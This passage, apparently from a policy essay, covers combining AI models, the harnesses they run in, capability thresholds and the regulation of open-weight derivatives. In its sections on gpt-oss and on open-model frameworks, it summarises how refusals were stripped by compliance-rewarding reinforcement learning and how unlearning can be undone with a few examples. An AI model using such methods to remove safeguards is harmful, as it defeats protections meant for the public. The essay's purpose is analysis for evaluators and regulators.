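Voting therefore raises the score from 70% to about 78%. If the models all fail on the same questions, voting doesn't help. Weak models can also outvote a strong one. If one model is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right only 79% of the time, so asking the strong model alone would be better.

Dividing a task avoids this problem, because each model keeps its skills and does only the part it is good at. In the invented example of Japanese maths problems, the Japanese model understood 90% of the questions, the maths model could do 80% of the maths, and a merge of the two solved 56%. If the Japanese model translated each question and the maths model solved the translation, together they could solve up to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Unlike merging, joint use doesn't need matching architectures or the restricted model's weights. But someone has to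 find a good way to divide the task, and details can get lost when one model passes its work to the other. Routing is also difficult, because the program has to predict which model will do better on each question.

A user can combine the two models only while they have access to both. A program that relies on Mythos loses Mythos's abilities as soon as Anthropic closes the account, whereas a distilled student model keeps what it learned. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under the June 2026 directive, every customer's program lost those models' abilities at once.

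### The Mixture-of-Agents experiment

In a well-known early experiment, *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined six open models and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a popular benchmark. The six models first answer a question separately. Each model then reads all six answers and writes a new one. Finally, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B combines the second set of answers into a single reply. The system generates 13 answers to every question but needs no training. It relies on the researchers' finding that several models wrote better answers after reading other models' answers, even when those were worse than what they could write themselves.

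The combination scored 65.1% on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. AlpacaEval 2.0 consists of 805 instructions typical of those people give chatbots. A judge based on GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an earlier version of GPT-4 and estimates the probability that the tested model's answer would be preferred. The score is the average of these estimates, adjusted so that answers don't win merely by being longer. It therefore measures the judge's preference for a model's answers, not the model's ability to solve hard problems. On MT-Bench, another test graded by GPT-4, the six models together scored 9.25 out of 10, slightly below GPT-4 Turbo's 9.31.

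Wang and colleagues also combined open models with a restricted one by having GPT-4o write the final reply. This system scored 65.7%, which was 8.2 points more than GPT-4o alone but only 0.6 points more than the open models without it. The 0.6-point difference is no larger than the usual variation between runs.

The researchers thought that the variety of models was part of the reason for these gains. In a simpler version with two layers, answers from six different models led to a score of 61.3%, and six answers from a single model led to 56.7%. A later study, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, found the opposite. They took six answers from WizardLM-2-8x22B, the strongest of the six models, and had the same Qwen model combine them:

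| Source of the six answers | Score in 2024 (%) | Score in 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Six different models | 61.3 | 59.1 |
| One model, not named in 2024 | 56.7 | – |
| WizardLM alone | 63.8 | 65.7 |

Li and colleagues suspect that the 2024 comparison used a weaker model for its repeated answers, and the 2024 paper's own figures support them. Elsewhere, the paper reports the same 56.7% score when Qwen1.5-110B supplies the answers, so Qwen was probably the unnamed model. When WizardLM supplies them, the score is 63.8%, which is higher than the score for the mixture of six.

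Li and colleagues then tried three small specialist models, one each for general knowledge, code and maths. In each subject, six answers from the best specialist beat all 13 mixtures they tested. In maths, the best mixture scored 67.6%, while the maths specialist scored 69.6% with a single answer. Two mixtures did win on a test that combined all three subjects, but the better one led by only 0.35 points. Across more than 200 experiments, results improved with both the quality and the variety of the answers, but were especially sensitive to quality.

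So later work did not confirm that mixing models was better than repeatedly sampling the best one. Someone with access to a strong restricted model would probably gain more by asking it several times than by adding answers from a weaker open model. Someone with only open models could do the same with the best of them. Both studies used models that are now old and tested short answers, so they don't show what happens when models do different parts of a long job.

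AlpacaEval also turned out to be a weak guide to capability. A fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2, with only 9 billion weights, later scored 76.7% on it. That score is little evidence that Gemma was more capable than GPT-4o, and the same caution applies to the scores of the six open models.

### How much depends on the surrounding software

Models that carry out long tasks run inside a program called a harness, or scaffold, which gives them instructions and tools and controls when they can try again. When two models are used together, the harness also controls which model does each part of the task. If the harness greatly affects what a model can do, a regulator who tests the model in a poor harness will underestimate its abilities.

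Some comparisons suggest that the harness has a very large effect. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites another team's finding on a benchmark of 89 tasks in a computer terminal. With the model fixed, pass rates ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the harness. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists a narrower range for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of this kind. Across nine harnesses, its scores ranged from 58.0% in Anthropic's own Claude Code to 79.8% in ForgeCode. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a similar effect in software repair, where changing the harness raised Grok 4's score by 14 to 16 points.

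A poor score may only mean that the harness was poorly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. Most earlier comparisons also ran each combination only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of the harness from chance.

Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and repeated many of the runs. No harness was consistently best. On the larger of their two sets of coding tasks, eight of the 12 differences between harnesses were within 5 points. On 45 hard tasks, changing the harness typically changed the result for 13% of them, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of these tasks whichever harness it used, while a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B, solved 10 to 15. However, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points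 below the other two with one model, and 14 points above one of them with another.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, separated the two effects statistically, using 143 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The analysis assumes that a system's chance *p* of passing a task follows this formula:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = m + h + c − b

Here *m* is the model's ability, *h* is the harness's contribution, *c* is an adjustment for the particular combination of model and harness, and *b* is the task's difficulty. Differences between models accounted for 88% of the variance in ability, harnesses for 8% and particular combinations for 4%.

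These shares are compatible with a wide range of scores. For a task that an average system passes half the time, Bulut's estimates imply that a model one standard deviation better than average would raise the pass rate to about 82%, and a harness one standard deviation better would raise it to about 62%. But moving from a very poor harness (two standard deviations below average) to a very good one (two above) would raise it from 28% to 72%.

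*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports similar results on 642 coding tasks, which three models attempted in three harnesses. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variance in results and the harness 0.3%, while differences between the tasks explained 32%. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of such systems, also concludes that a good harness still needs a strong model. A regulator should therefore consider first which models a system uses, but a harness could still move a system across a capability threshold if the system's score was already close.

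The harness can matter much more when the model is weak. Riegler and colleagues built a system around a model with only 1.2 billion weights and tested it on a small program containing nine planted flaws. The full system found all nine, relying almost entirely on conventional software tools. When the researchers removed the parts they had built by hand, the model pointed to two of the flawed lines but could not confirm any flaw by making the program crash.

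The researchers had tuned the full system on the same nine flaws, so its perfect score doesn't show how well it would do on other programs. They also tested only one size of model, and a stronger one might not have needed the extra parts. The comparison does show that people testing a whole system can mistake an ability that comes from the surrounding software for the model's own. Restricting that model would then achieve little, because someone could replace it with another.

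Tests of individual models can also miss dangers. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that people can misuse models in combination even when each seems safe by itself.

### A weaker model as a safeguard

Anthropic also uses two models together, but to keep dangerous abilities from the public. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and suspected distillation attempts. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic said fewer than 5% of sessions on average were affected, and the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

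Fable 5 was therefore two models sold under one name, which made it hard to test. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers could not readily tell which model was answering, and the fallback rate on the ProgramBench benchmark was 100%. The blogger paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the next version, Fable 5.1, scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, and attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with unrelated tasks.

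A regulator who tested only the public version would learn what most customers could do with it, but not what the stronger model could do by itself. The regulator would need both results, because the safeguard works only while Anthropic controls which model answers, and anyone else who builds a system from two models controls that themselves.

### Who should test the whole system?

Riegler and colleagues argue that whoever controls a system and can foresee what it will do should have to assess it. For a model inside a harness, that is usually the person or company that combined them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already applies this principle to other products. A manufacturer that builds a component into a product must check the component and is responsible for the security of the whole product, even if the component is free, open-source software.

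The AI Act has no obvious category for someone who only builds a harness, the software around an existing model. The Commission's one-third rule can't cover the builder, because building a harness uses no training compute. Several of the Act's other duties begin when a company puts a system on the market or into service, which may never happen if the company built the system only for its own tests. Riegler and colleagues accept that lawyers might stretch an existing category to cover the builder, but Riegler and colleagues think the result would be uncertain.

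Riegler and colleagues also doubt that model developers could do all the testing. A developer learns only what its own prompts and tools can get out of a model, and someone with a better harness may get more. They want developers to at least publish their results and test conditions, and they want independent testers to have the resources to test further.

Riegler and colleagues accept the obvious objection that someone who assembles a system to cause harm won't test it and report the results. The duty they propose is for companies and evaluators that publish or rely on capability figures, and they still consider limits on models necessary for people who would ignore that duty. They also concede that the best argument for restricting access to a model is the difficulty of predicting what others will get out of it.

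The objection rules out relying on assemblers alone, but a duty on them could still improve the systems that ordinary companies build. Deciding who should have that duty is harder. A bank that uses one model to write letters and another to check them has assembled a system, and so has a student who pastes one chatbot's answer into another. Regulators can't use compute to tell these systems from dangerous ones. A workable duty would need another trigger, such as the kind of work a system does or the size of the company that runs it.

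Enbridge can check a finished blend because every barrel has to enter its pipeline, but people can combine AI models on their own computers without submitting the result to anyone. If one of the models is restricted, its developer can at least make customers describe and test the systems they connect it to, and can cut off those who refuse, but nobody can do this if all the models are open.

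## Capability tests on open-weight models and their derivatives

A developer can test an open-weight model before releasing it, but afterwards anyone can train it further or merge it with another model. A test of the released model alone may therefore be a poor guide to what people will eventually be able to do with it.

### How a capability threshold works

Developers begin by describing a danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, rates a model's biological capability "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and "Critical" if it could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

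Nobody can safely test this directly, so OpenAI uses substitutes, such as questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a level. A group of company leaders then weighs the results and can ask for more evidence, such as tests by outside experts. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and is supposed to stop development until it has specified them.

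In August 2026, OpenAI suspected that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was Critical in cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company paused some training and announced that it was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating, its first at that level, and in *Path to Astra* described stronger safeguards for the model's release. So a model that reaches even the highest threshold needs more safeguards but is not necessarily banned.

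Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although Mythos's hacking ability is one reason Anthropic restricts the model. A company can also decide that it has met a threshold before any of its models has. In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research because of what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 had reached that level, though it called this assessment uncertain.

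Substitute tests are imprecise and models improve between tests, so developers usually leave a safety margin. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model without stronger safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. As of 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used alert thresholds to warn the company that a model might reach a danger level before the next round of tests. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of tests as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

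These policies make each company responsible for its own models. OpenAI's framework covers the release of a model's weights, and recommends fine-tuning the model as part of the tests for such a release. It also covers OpenAI's own distilled models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. A model that OpenAI distils or fine-tunes from one below High ordinarily needs no extra safeguards. That is reasonable for a model with one parent, but it would be risky for a merge, because two harmless parents can have complementary skills.

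Anthropic recommends that developers guard against attackers who steal or modify weights, which would include anyone who merged a stolen copy of Mythos with another model. But neither company's policy would require the company to test a student model that an outsider trained on its model's answers. In the EU, the Commission could designate such a student as posing systemic risk if it knew about the model.

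### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained copies of the larger version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and at least $1 million of computing time, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a comparable model from scratch.

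Removing the model's safeguards was easy. An extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained copy scored higher than human experts. A developer who ran that test only on the released version would have learned almost nothing about the model's ability in biology.

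The researchers compared the retrained copies with the original and with OpenAI's restricted model o3. In biology, they also compared them with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Released gpt-oss | Much better on some tests, partly because it no longer refused | Slightly better at most, within the margin of error |
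| o3 | Behind on three of OpenAI's four tests, one point ahead on the other, and about level on outside tests | Level or behind on every test |
| Other open models | Mostly level or slightly ahead | Not compared |

OpenAI had already rated o3 below High, so the researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a little to the existing danger. They gave gpt-oss extra training and tools but tested other open models mostly without these additions. Its lead over those models would probably have been smaller if they had received the same additions.

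In one cybersecurity experiment, a form of distillation, the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions from an unreleased precursor of o3, but its scores did not improve. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. By contrast, the s1 researchers got large gains from 1,000 examples. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in reasoning and tool use, so a few more worked solutions may have added little.

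Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training data was small and had gaps, their harness was simple, and they did not try further pre-training on biology. They add that using gpt-oss together with other language models might have raised its scores, but they did not report any attempt to merge it with another model. The study therefore estimates what one kind of attacker could do with gpt-oss, mostly by training it further.

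### When each step is small

Much of the case for releasing gpt-oss rested on marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to what people can already do with other models. Wallace and colleagues warn that marginal risk isn't enough by itself, because a series of open releases could reach a high or critical level without any single large jump.

Suppose developers accept any release that scores no more than 5 points above the best existing open model. If the best model scores 60 and the danger level is 80, the fourth release can reach it:

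60 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 80

Each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. Derivatives make this worse, because someone can post a merge online that raises the score of the best available model without any developer having decided to accept the risk. The next release would then look like a smaller step than it was.

Company policies partly allow for this. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic has to assess the absolute risk of its models as well as the marginal risk. If its decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, its board and an independent trust must approve the report that justifies the decision.

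A dangerous open model distilled from a restricted one could weaken the case for restricting the original. Anthropic could argue that limits on Mythos no longer achieve much if anyone can download a distilled model with the same skills.

### Judging an open model by what others could make of it

In November 2026 Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which covers the most capable open models. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced user could get out of its weights. They would judge a proprietary model with its safeguards in place, because its developer can keep them running. An open model should therefore count as crossing the same threshold at a lower capability on release than a proprietary model.

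Most users could not retrain a large model, but a professional team could remove its safeguards and post the result for anyone with suitable hardware to run. The developer would have no way to take the model back or find out who was using it.

Tse and colleagues want developers to attack their own models before release, by retraining them and editing their weights, and to check whether built-in safeguards survive changes such as distillation and merging. Current safeguards usually don't survive such changes. Unlearning, for example, is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, but researchers have undone leading methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples.

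Tse and colleagues have more confidence in filtering dangerous material out of the data before pre-training, because users can't reactivate something a model never learned. But users could add the missing knowledge by merging the model with one whose developer had not filtered its data, or by distilling it from a teacher model. Filtering can also be too weak to make a difference. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biology scores.

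Under the framework, developers would publish low-risk models in full and hold back those that cross a red line. For models in between, they could give access to vetted researchers first or release the model in stages. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Security partners tested it before wider access began, and the company published the weights last. Staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but as with an immediate release, the developer can't recall the weights once they are published.

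The framework does not specify how much lower the threshold for an open model should be. A fixed discount probably wouldn't work. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with the model's size. They would also consider how well society could cope with the harm, which makes sense but is hard to quantify.

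Another problem is that their definition of a well-resourced user includes groups with money, data and computing power comparable to the developer's own team. Such a group might be able to build a dangerous model without the release, so counting everything it could extract from the released model may exaggerate what the release adds. The attacker in the gpt-oss study, who can retrain a model but not build one from scratch, seems a better standard.

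### One model, several verdicts

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 80 on a test of some dangerous skill, and an open model scores 60 on release. Someone trains it further, which adds 15 points. Someone else merges the result with another model, which adds 10. The verdict depends on when the test takes place and which changes it allows for:

| What the tester measures | Score | Over the limit? |
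|---|---|---|
| The model as released | 60 | No |
| Before release, with trial retraining | 75 | No |
| Before release, with trial retraining and a trial merge | 85 | Yes |
| The retrained model, when someone posts it | 75 | No |
| The merged model, when someone posts it | 85 | Yes |

If a developer retrained the model but didn't merge it, the model would score 75 and the developer could release it. If the regulator required a safety margin of 5 points, a score of 75 would be just high enough to block the release.

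The regulator could reach the same verdicts by lowering the limit on the released model's score. It would subtract 15 from 80 to allow for retraining, giving a limit of 65, and the model would pass with its score of 60. If it subtracted 25 to allow for the merge as well, the limit would be 55 and the model would fail. Lowering the limit takes less work than retraining and merging every model before release, but it works only if the regulator can predict the gains.

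Gains from merging are especially hard to predict. Heavy retraining can make a model merge badly, so the merge in this example might have lowered the score. But Sakana's merged model scored 22 points higher on Japanese maths than the best of the models it combined. A suitable model to merge with might not exist yet at the time of the test. Tse and colleagues want developers to test again after material changes to their own models or to how they release them, but a new model from another company could change the result just as much.

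The partner model's own score also matters. If the partner already scored 84, a merged model that scored 85 would be weak evidence against releasing the first model, because anyone could have used the partner alone. The same result would be a real reason for concern if both parents scored well below 80. A developer who assumed the best possible partner would have to hold back almost every model, so a sensible pre-release test would use the strongest compatible models that people can already download.

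### Thousands of derivatives and nobody to test them

Testing each derivative when it appears would avoid these predictions, but there are too many derivatives to test. A worst-case test might cost $1 million per model, the low end of the budget that OpenAI imagined for its attacker. At that price, testing the 10,000 or more merges that Wang, Gu and colleagues made for one study would cost at least $10 billion. Simple automated tests would be much cheaper but easier to get wrong.

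People who make derivatives often lack the money and expertise to test them for dangerous skills. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes. Because the original developer no longer controls the model, they see the sites that host models and the companies that deploy them as the main places left for identity checks and monitoring.

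A hosting site could run quick tests on new uploads and reserve more thorough ones for models whose parents raise concern. It might look closely at a merge of a strong biology model and a strong planning model but let through a merge of two storytelling models. OpenAI's practice of normally accepting a derivative if its parent was below the High threshold would save even more work. Both approaches require knowing which models went into the derivative. People can also share models privately or on another site, so the most dangerous ones might never be screened.

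### Finding a model's parents

Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's parents on its page, but relies largely on them to do so accurately. Someone who merged Midnight Miqu with another model, for example, could leave out both its ancestry and its maker's warning about personal use. Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on a model do not reliably carry over to the derivatives people upload.

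Many restrictions would disappear even if most uploaders copied them from the parent model's page. If 80% of uploaders did so at each generation, only about a third of models would still list a given restriction after five generations, because 0.8⁵ is about 0.33.

If the record is missing or false, the weights themselves can reveal a model's parents. Take the three-weight example from the section on merging. An investigator finds a model with weights 1.3, 2.45 and −1.1 and suspects that someone made it from the maths model and the code model. Subtracting the base model's weights leaves changes of 0.3, 0.45 and −0.1. If the suspicion is right, some amount *a* of the maths task vector and some amount *c* of the code task vector should add up to those changes:

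a(0.6, 0.1, 0.4) + c(0, 0.8, −0.6) = (0.3, 0.45, −0.1)

The first weight gives *a* = 0.5, and the second then gives *c* = 0.5. The third weight is consistent with these values, since 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1. This could be a coincidence with only three weights, but a close match across billions of weights would be overwhelming evidence.

More elaborate merges need a different check. The TIES merge of the same two models has weights of 1.6, 2.8 and −1.6, and no values of *a* and *c* fit all three. But the first weight is identical to the maths model's and the other two are identical to the code model's, and a pattern like that across billions of weights would be just as revealing. Further training would shift all the weights a little, so the investigator would have to look for the best fit instead of an exact one, and enough training could hide the parents altogether.

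An investigator also needs the weights of the suspected parent models. Anyone can compare a new model with Kimi, but only Anthropic could check whether a model posted online contains weights stolen from Mythos. A regulator would have to ask Anthropic to run the comparison or hand over the weights.

Tse and colleagues describe research on identifying a variant's base model and on watermarking a model's weights so that even modified copies can be recognized. They accept that people can defeat both methods with some effort. Other researchers are mapping public collections of models into a searchable atlas, which could help an investigator decide which parent models to check first.

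Comparing weights would identify only Kimi as a parent of the distilled model in the opening example, so a regulator would still have to test the model to find out what it had learned from Mythos.
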